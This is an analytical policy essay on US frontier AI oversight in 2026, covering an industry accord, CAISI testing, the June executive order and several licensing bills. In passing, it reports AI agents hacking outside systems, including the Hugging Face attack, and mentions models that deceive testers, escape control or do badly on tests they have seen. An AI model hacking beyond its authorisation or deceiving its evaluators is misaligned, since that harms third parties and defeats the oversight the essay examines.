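Several signatories presented the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was not "the only thing we will ever do". Amodei also called it a start and said that how to address the risks was still under discussion. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

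Trump based his argument on expertise, saying the models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The argument has some merit, since most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the developers. But the accord's third layer also relies on outsiders examining the models. An evaluator hired by a government could do the same work as one hired by a company, provided the government can pay enough and compel access.

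Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made a version of the argument about speed when he said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. A page of general duties will stay current longer than a statute full of technical limits, but Congress could put equally general duties into a statute and leave the technical limits to an agency that can revise them.

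The Associated Press found academics divided over the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents.

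News on the day of the signing supported Jia's view. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's first two layers depend on staff noticing problems. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff did notice, but they had no one who could make the executives act. A committee that received the warnings directly might have forced them to act, but only if it had the power to stop the tests.

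Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued instead that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. With liability, lawmakers do not need to know in advance which test is dangerous, because managers have a reason to find out if their company has to pay for the harm.

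Plaintiffs in a class action accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face attack, and argue that the company cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own. But courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than everything it owned.

The accord also raises some concern about regulatory capture. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. This doesn't show that the donations influenced the accord, since Trump opposed new AI rules and may have wanted a light agreement regardless.

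### Displacing a law or preparing one

The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into laws or regulations over time. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies committed to the steps whether or not that happens.

The accord probably didn't displace a law that would otherwise have passed. Congress was already at an impasse, and on the morning of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. But the accord gave opponents of legislation an argument against it. According to Basu, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as done and declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who signed the accord, thought the work had only begun.

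If Congress codifies the steps, the law will require committees and audits but will not make developers get a regulator's permission. The accord therefore favours mandated committees as the starting point for a law. Legislators would still have to define independence and decide whether the committee can stop a release, and the companies are most likely to resist on these points. By early December 2026 Congress had codified none of the four steps, although some members had introduced bills that go much further.

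### What happened next

At the signing, Trump promised that within days he would name an official to oversee the agreement. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will co-lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

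Trump quickly named an overseer, but it is less clear what became of the ten-person panel. The force may have replaced it, but the members named in these reports are senior officials with other jobs, and there is no sign that they receive the auditors' reports or check whether the committees exist. The trade commission does have its own powers. It sent its legal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic ten days after the announcement, though nothing public connects them to the accord.

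None of the six companies seems to have announced a new board committee in response to the accord by early December, though OpenAI already had one. Since the accord doesn't require an announcement, some of the others may have acted privately or decided that an existing committee was enough. Some signatories have also made promises elsewhere. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia agreed to ten principles for responsible development, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III.

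### What Anthropic already had

Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had committed to them. Anthropic had gone further than most in limiting its managers' control of the board. In 2023 it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its directors.

The trust partly solves the independence problem that the accord leaves open, because people without a financial stake in the company help decide who sits on the board. But choosing directors is a slow way to influence a release, and the trust was not designed to approve individual models. Under the original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

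A company can easily change a voluntary rule. Anthropic, for example, dropped its safety framework's commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision when it organised a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

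Less than two weeks after that statement, Anthropic paused anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

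Anthropic's decision to wait six weeks is good evidence that managers sometimes accept costly delays that no law requires. It is weaker evidence for relying on managers to do so, since the company can end the delay whenever it chooses. Nothing in the accord would give a board committee the power to hold Anthropic to it.

The effect on the industry may also be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A board committee with a binding veto would face much the same limit, because it could hold back only its own company's models.

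## Government review before release under the June 2026 executive order

A government can apply the same check to every developer. The US government now examines some frontier models before release, under agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and under an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Neither gives officials the power to refuse a release, but they delayed releases in 2026 through export controls and informal requests.

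### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can't tell from refusals alone whether a model is capable of planning a cyberattack. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations, some of which can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

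The developer still decides what to do with the results. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that CAISI is not independent of industry, because it works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. A developer that disliked CAISI's findings could stop sharing its models. But developers don't fund CAISI, so it has less reason to please them than an evaluator they hire would. Hatheway also gives no example of CAISI softening a finding.

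Money may be a bigger problem for CAISI than independence. The think tank IFP has estimated the resources CAISI would need to do everything the administration has asked of it, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* covers the debate in Congress.

| Annual funding for CAISI | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026, unchanged for three years | $10 million | FedScoop |
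| The same, plus a share of a federal loan | About $15 million | IFP |
| H.R. 9363, a bill to establish CAISI in law | $20 million | FedScoop |
| The president's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | IFP |
| Cost of all its assigned tasks | At least $84 million | IFP |
| Eventual need, according to the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte | Close to $100 million | FedScoop |

No reliable public count of CAISI's staff seems to exist. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's $15 million budget would pay for roughly 43 people and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI said it had used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own systems before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Even at two dollars an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, nearly a tenth of CAISI's budget.

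Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that CAISI could use more resources and that the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies. Congress could address both problems. IFP calculates that CAISI would have $850 million a year if the United States spent as large a share of its budget on AI evaluation as Britain does.

### From 90 days to 30

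The executive order arose from officials' alarm at Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had restricted access to it. A May draft would have let developers submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to The Portland Medium.

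Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed the signing that day, while executives he had invited were on their way to the ceremony. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks had called Trump to object, and that Musk and Zuckerberg had made similar calls. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the plan. He now feared that voluntary vetting would in practice work as a licensing system that slowed releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

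Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had already rebuked Kevin Hassett, an adviser, for suggesting that the government might license models much as it approves medicines. Wiles said the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Trump signed a new version of the order twelve days after the postponement. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to the earlier version. The new order allowed up to 30 days for government review instead of 90.

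This is strong evidence that a few people in the industry had access to the president. Officials from several agencies had negotiated the text for weeks, and Musk and Zuckerberg, who helped stop it, were developing models that it might have covered. It's weaker evidence that the industry dictated the result. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the voluntary system, the order came back within two weeks with its main features intact, and nobody has said publicly who chose 30 days. There was also a reasonable case for a shorter period, since developers release new frontier models every few months and a 90-day wait could use up much of a model's time as the best available.

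Kahn cites a poll of Republicans in which 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. This suggests that voters were not asking for less review. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns on the dangers of AI, so the wording may have raised these figures, but the majorities are large.

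### What the order asks of developers

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. They must develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director determines which models qualify. The order does not mention CAISI, though officials must consult the Commerce Department through CAISI's parent agency.

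A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is likely to qualify. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer also jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early so they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply.

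The tests the order requires cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its testers, would not qualify for review on those grounds, though CAISI could still look for such dangers under its own agreements. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if the NSA finds something alarming on the twenty-ninth day. It rules out mandatory licensing but creates no rights that developers could enforce in court if officials kept them waiting.

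The order is therefore a weak way to decide whether a model is safe to release. It makes more sense as a way to give defenders a head start. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. The review does some good if a hospital's software supplier can use a model to find flaws a few weeks before attackers get access to the model, even if nobody considers stopping the release.

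The classified threshold complicates a safety committee's work. The hypothetical developer set its threshold at breaking into ten networks, but the NSA might consider eight dangerous. The order lets officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so the committee might learn of the difference only if officials chose to tell the company and someone with a security clearance could pass it on.

### Releases the government delayed

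Officials were already restricting models before the order. In the spring, the White House reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. But officials did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to it, Kahn reports, and no published rule explained the difference.

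Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive against Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). His wording suggests that Anthropic changed something to satisfy officials, but it does not show what.

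OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of a delay linked to pre-release review. Two White House offices asked the company to stagger the release, and OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, with the government approving each customer's access (Quartz (2026)). OpenAI announced the limited release on the same day that Mythos 5 returned. Officials were improvising because the framework required by the order did not exist yet.

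OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. But Tom's Hardware reports that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without government approval. The government's request was hard to refuse because OpenAI had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a competitor.

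The White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, and the company scheduled general release for July 9 (Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The limited phase therefore lasted 13 days. It may have delayed general release by less than that, because OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before launch. No public evidence shows that the review changed the model.

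Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that Sol had not reached the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government held back a model that OpenAI's own rules apparently allowed it to release. Officials may have seen a danger that OpenAI missed, or they may only have wanted more time. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether the government's review was better than OpenAI's or just stricter.

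OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime", and critics warned that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies. The different treatment of Mythos and GPT-5.5 lends some support to that warning. Sacks, who had feared this kind of licensing, said in June that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

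By September the review was also affecting other governments. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to a report covered in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This protects American networks first but leaves an experienced outside evaluator less time to find problems before release.

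### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the final text with invited companies. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, and the White House did not plan to publish it.

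Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios for its August *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. One participant quoted in Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents in which an unreleased model causes harm, as one did to Hugging Face.

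During the review, models must stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them, and "employees" have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which most rules about release ignore. The word could also refer to government employees, since the order calls for protection against insiders who might leak or steal a model. Either way, the restriction would come late, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and staff may have used them for months by then.

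Smaller companies and developers of open models complained that they had little say. They were largely absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Semafor reports concern that firms without a briefing may not volunteer for a process they know little about. The framework leaves out open models, which spares their developers a review and could help them catch up with the leading companies. But some of these developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that most worry US officials.

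More than 25 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework in September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that rules shared only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench their models. Not all of the large companies wanted secrecy. On the day of the meeting, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for a national framework with "defined criteria, timelines" and a process for deploying models quickly (SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026)).

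The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. An official told Axios only that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would broadcast them. There is a good security argument for withholding some of the material, since detailed hacking tests could show adversaries which attacks American officials fear, and developers could train a model to do badly on tests they had seen. The coalition accepts that the government may withhold some parts for such reasons. But the order already classifies the tests and the threshold separately. Publishing how long a review lasts, who conducts it and how a company can challenge a finding would reveal little to an attacker.

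### Classified knowledge and outside checks

Government testers' main advantage is their access to secret intelligence about attackers, and the NSA has the most access. Kahn points out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have this access or the NSA's command of advanced hacking techniques. The order's choice of the NSA as judge is therefore reasonable for cybersecurity, even though CAISI has more experience working with developers.

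The shift towards the NSA has also reduced what the public learns. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI had published security flaws in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, which helped businesses decide whether to use those models. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to have CAISI continue its work alongside the agency and publish as much as possible.

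The NSA's director also plays a leading role in setting the threshold and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside body is responsible for catching errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for funding. The agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time from a review that lasts only 30 days. The federation also wants published criteria for choosing trusted partners, so that a company refused early access could see which ones it had failed to meet.

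## Bills to license frontier models

A licensing law would explicitly give officials the power they improvised in June 2026, with written grounds for refusal and a way to appeal. Members of Congress have proposed such laws since 2023, but Congress has passed none.

### The 2023 proposals

One of the first prominent calls for licensing came from the industry. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. That September the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license the most advanced general-purpose models if developers managed risks,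 tested models before release and reported incidents.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a paper with 24 authors, makes the fullest argument from that year. It gives three reasons for regulating frontier models before harm occurs: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and capabilities spread quickly. The paper calls self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to be enough. It suggests that governments could let a supervisory authority penalise developers that break safety standards, or could license the release of models and perhaps their development. It does not choose between these options, and it admits that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a statute. Half of the paper's six main authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

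A law can require licences at several stages of AI development. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Gregory Smith (2024) uses Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. If only release required a licence, a rival country could still steal the model from an insecure data centre during training.

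The table compares three later bills, named after their main sponsors.

| | Romney (2024) | Hawley-Blumenthal (2025) | Sanders-Casar (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations or more |
| Who decides | A new office in the Commerce Department | The Energy Department runs tests; the developer decides | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
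| If officials do nothing | The developer can release the model | The developer can release the model once it has complied | The developer cannot release the model |
| Main penalties | Up to ten years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day | Fines of at least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |
| Progress | Lapsed in January 2025 | Sent to committee in September 2025 | Introduced in September 2026 |

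### The Romney bill

U.S. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican about to retire, and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office led by a Senate-confirmed official with national security experience.

Developers would not have needed permission to train a model, but they would have had to follow federal standards for security and adversarial testing. Before releasing it, they would have had to run a test designed by the office and submit the results with a written notice. The test would have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have compared what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do without any model above the threshold. That baseline would have included smaller models,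 so a frontier model would have looked less dangerous as smaller ones improved.

The head of the office could then choose whether to open a review. Officials would have 90 days from the date they accepted the notice, so they could gain time by sending back a notice they considered incomplete. They could forbid release only if they found that the developer had not done enough about one of the listed risks to national security. They would have to explain a refusal to the developer, which could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce secretary. Each could take another 90 days, so a developer that lost the first review and tried both could wait about nine months.

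The bill gives the office a veto but does not require prior approval. It outlaws releasing a model that the office has forbidden, but it does not make developers wait for the office's decision. The Commerce secretary could have required them to wait by issuing rules on timing. Without such rules, a developer could notify the office on Monday and publish the model's weights on Tuesday, making a refusal three months later useless. The office would also have no clear power to withdraw a model that had passed its review, even if users later found a danger that the test had missed.

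The main change for the hypothetical developer whose model broke into nine of twenty networks is that the government would set the limit and the time allowed for each attempt. The developer would still run the test. Officials could demand more material, but they would probably learn of an engineer's doubts only if they did.

The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended and Romney left the Senate.

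### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, is much weaker than the framework Hawley and Blumenthal published two years earlier. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers could release a covered model only if they took part and gave the department whatever it asked for, which could include the code, training data and weights.

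The bill sets no standard that a model must pass. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks, and the developer could release the model whatever the findings. The bill does not require testing to finish before release, although the department might make that a condition of participation. In effect, it would make CAISI's voluntary testing compulsory. The tests would cover more kinds of danger than those in the Romney bill, including models that deceive their operators or escape their control.

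Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would defer the decision on licensing. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and would update it every year. It would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

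Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. That is plausible, since the Commerce Department delayed releases in 2026 without a licensing law, and officials who had a model's weights and a worrying test report would be in a stronger position to do so. But the tests would be classified, so a developer might be able to ignore a bad result without the public learning of it.

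LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The testing programme could still pass as part of broader legislation. A proposal from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes a programme with the same name in the same department, alongside rules on children's use of chatbots.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would require a licence for some models and ban others.

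The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would immediately halt work on models above its threshold until a new Department of AI was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026). The pause could last indefinitely if Congress did not fund the department or the president nominated nobody to run it. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such a model. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the company would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

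The bill would ban other systems outright, and the department could not approve them. One is superintelligence, which the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving people. Nobody could develop, possess or fund a banned system, or use it inside a company. Of the three bills, only this one would clearly have forbidden the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

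It might also forbid much of what developers already sell. Reason notes that the sponsors described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, both listed traits. The hypothetical model might therefore be illegal whether it broke into nine networks or two. The definition of superintelligence may also cover current models. Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released Astra, which Greg Brockman said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a model that has them might not be banned outright. But developers may not be able to remove an ability as general as deception and still have a useful model.

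Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, though Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who in 2023 urged the Senate to create an AI agency, opposed it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, which he thought might attract Republican votes. The full bill had not become law by early December 2026.

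### The case for a licence

Unlike a stop order, a licence can put the burden of proof on the developer, which usually knows more about the model than officials do. This matters most when the evidence is unclear. A score of nine out of twenty on a disputed test doesn't prove that a model is safe or dangerous, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The Sanders-Casar bill puts it on the developer. Under the Romney bill, the developer supplies the evidence, but the model goes ahead unless officials find a risk.

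A licensing decision can also be open to public scrutiny and challenge, unlike decisions by OpenAI's committee or the White House's reviewers. A statute could set grounds and deadlines for decisions and create a right of appeal. The Romney bill would have allowed only some scrutiny and challenge. The office would have explained a refusal only to the developer, and given Congress an annual count of its reviews and their outcomes. The bill let developers appeal against a refusal but gave people who might be harmed no way to appeal against an approval.

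The best argument for a licence is probably that it binds competitors too. If a safety committee holds back its company's model, the company may lose customers to a rival that launches in three weeks, whereas a licence requirement applies to both companies. Anthropic's training delay was forecast to have only a small effect, which shows how little one developer can do alone.

Competition also makes promises of restraint hard to keep. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if safeguards fell behind, and accuses all three of taking no meaningful steps to honour those pledges. Anthropic's later delay weakens the accusation, though the delay was voluntary.

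### Whether a licence protects the leading companies

Altman's support for licensing in 2023 made critics suspicious, because OpenAI was then the best-known developer. Licensing can help established companies, which already have lawyers and safety testers and which officials are likely to consult when designing the tests. A newcomer has to pay for an application and wait for an answer before it has earned anything from its model. Smith, who favours licensing, warns that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies.

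A high threshold is the main way to avoid burdening small companies with licensing. A leading chip of 2024 could perform roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and, at two dollars an hour, cost nearly $140 million. A company that can spend that much on one training run can afford to apply for a license. At the Sanders-Casar threshold the cost falls to about $14 million, so the bill would cover much smaller companies.

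A high compute threshold protects newcomers by leaving their models unchecked, and a fixed one goes out of date as algorithms improve and better chips make it cheaper to reach. The Romney bill states that new requirements should not bar new entrants, but only as a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force.

The leading companies' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether licensing would protect them. In 2025 Altman told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and in 2026 OpenAI objected to making government review the long-term default. OpenAI would have had less reason to object if it expected a licence to protect it. The complaints about the White House's unpublished framework suggest that going without a licensing law does not keep the market open either. Published criteria would help smaller developers more than the present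 arrangement does.

### Expertise, delay and presidential power

Officials can't judge models well without experts, and Smith acknowledges that most such experts work in industry and universities. The Romney bill would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, and borrow staff from at least eight other agencies. The $50 million it authorised would pay for about 140 people at IFP's estimate of staff costs, leaving nothing for computing. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides no new money, though the Energy Department already has national laboratories, powerful computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. Congress could give regulators the experts they need, but only by spending much more than it gives CAISI now.

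Delay worries people who see AI as a race with China, as Trump does. This objection is fairly weak against a licence for release alone. During a 90-day review, an American developer could keep improving its model and using it internally, although it would lose sales that help pay for the next one. The Romney bill also covered any model available to users in the United States, so a Chinese developer would, in principle, have faced the same review. The objection is stronger against a pause on development, because Chinese developers could keep training while American ones stopped. Sanders and Casar propose international agreements and export controls to prevent this, but their pause would start before any agreement existed.

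Licensing would also give the president's appointees power over some of the country's most valuable companies. They could use it to reward allies or to punish a developer for its politics. Under the Romney bill, a developer refused by one presidential appointee would appeal to another. Smith raises the possibility of an independent commission, but none of the three bills creates one. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also create a security risk, because a department that collected several developers' weights would be an obvious target for spies.

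Supporters of licensing can reply that the executive already has much of this power, and that its uneven treatment of Mythos and GPT-5.5 followed no published rule. A statute that limited refusals to a few listed risks and required officials to explain each refusal would give courts standards to enforce. But judges often defer to officials on national security, and a lawsuit could easily outlast a model's commercial life. Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls against models that had passed review, or officials could use those controls instead of refusing a license.

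### Committees inside the developer

None of the three bills gives a developer's safety committee a role. The 2023 framework came closest, by making a licence depend on the developer's own risk management. The Romney bill would have let managers file test results without first showing them to the company's directors. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a board of experts to advise the new department rather than developers.

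A committee with powers like those of OpenAI's could still refuse to let managers apply for permission. No licensing bill would protect the committee if managers tried to bypass it or replace its members. The bills could make better use of such committees by also requiring them to sign the test results and attach any objections from staff. In the hypothetical case, the regulator would then receive the engineer's doubts about the time limit along with the score of nine.

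## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals: private verifiers and public stop orders

Licensed private inspectors can also bring an engineer's doubts to the government. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would make the largest developers hire such inspectors, which it calls independent verification organizations. Developers would not need permission to release a model, but the Commerce secretary could stop one in an emergency.

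Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill had five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had published an earlier draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

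### Three tiers of developers

The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Heavier duties depend on what the company and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
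| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

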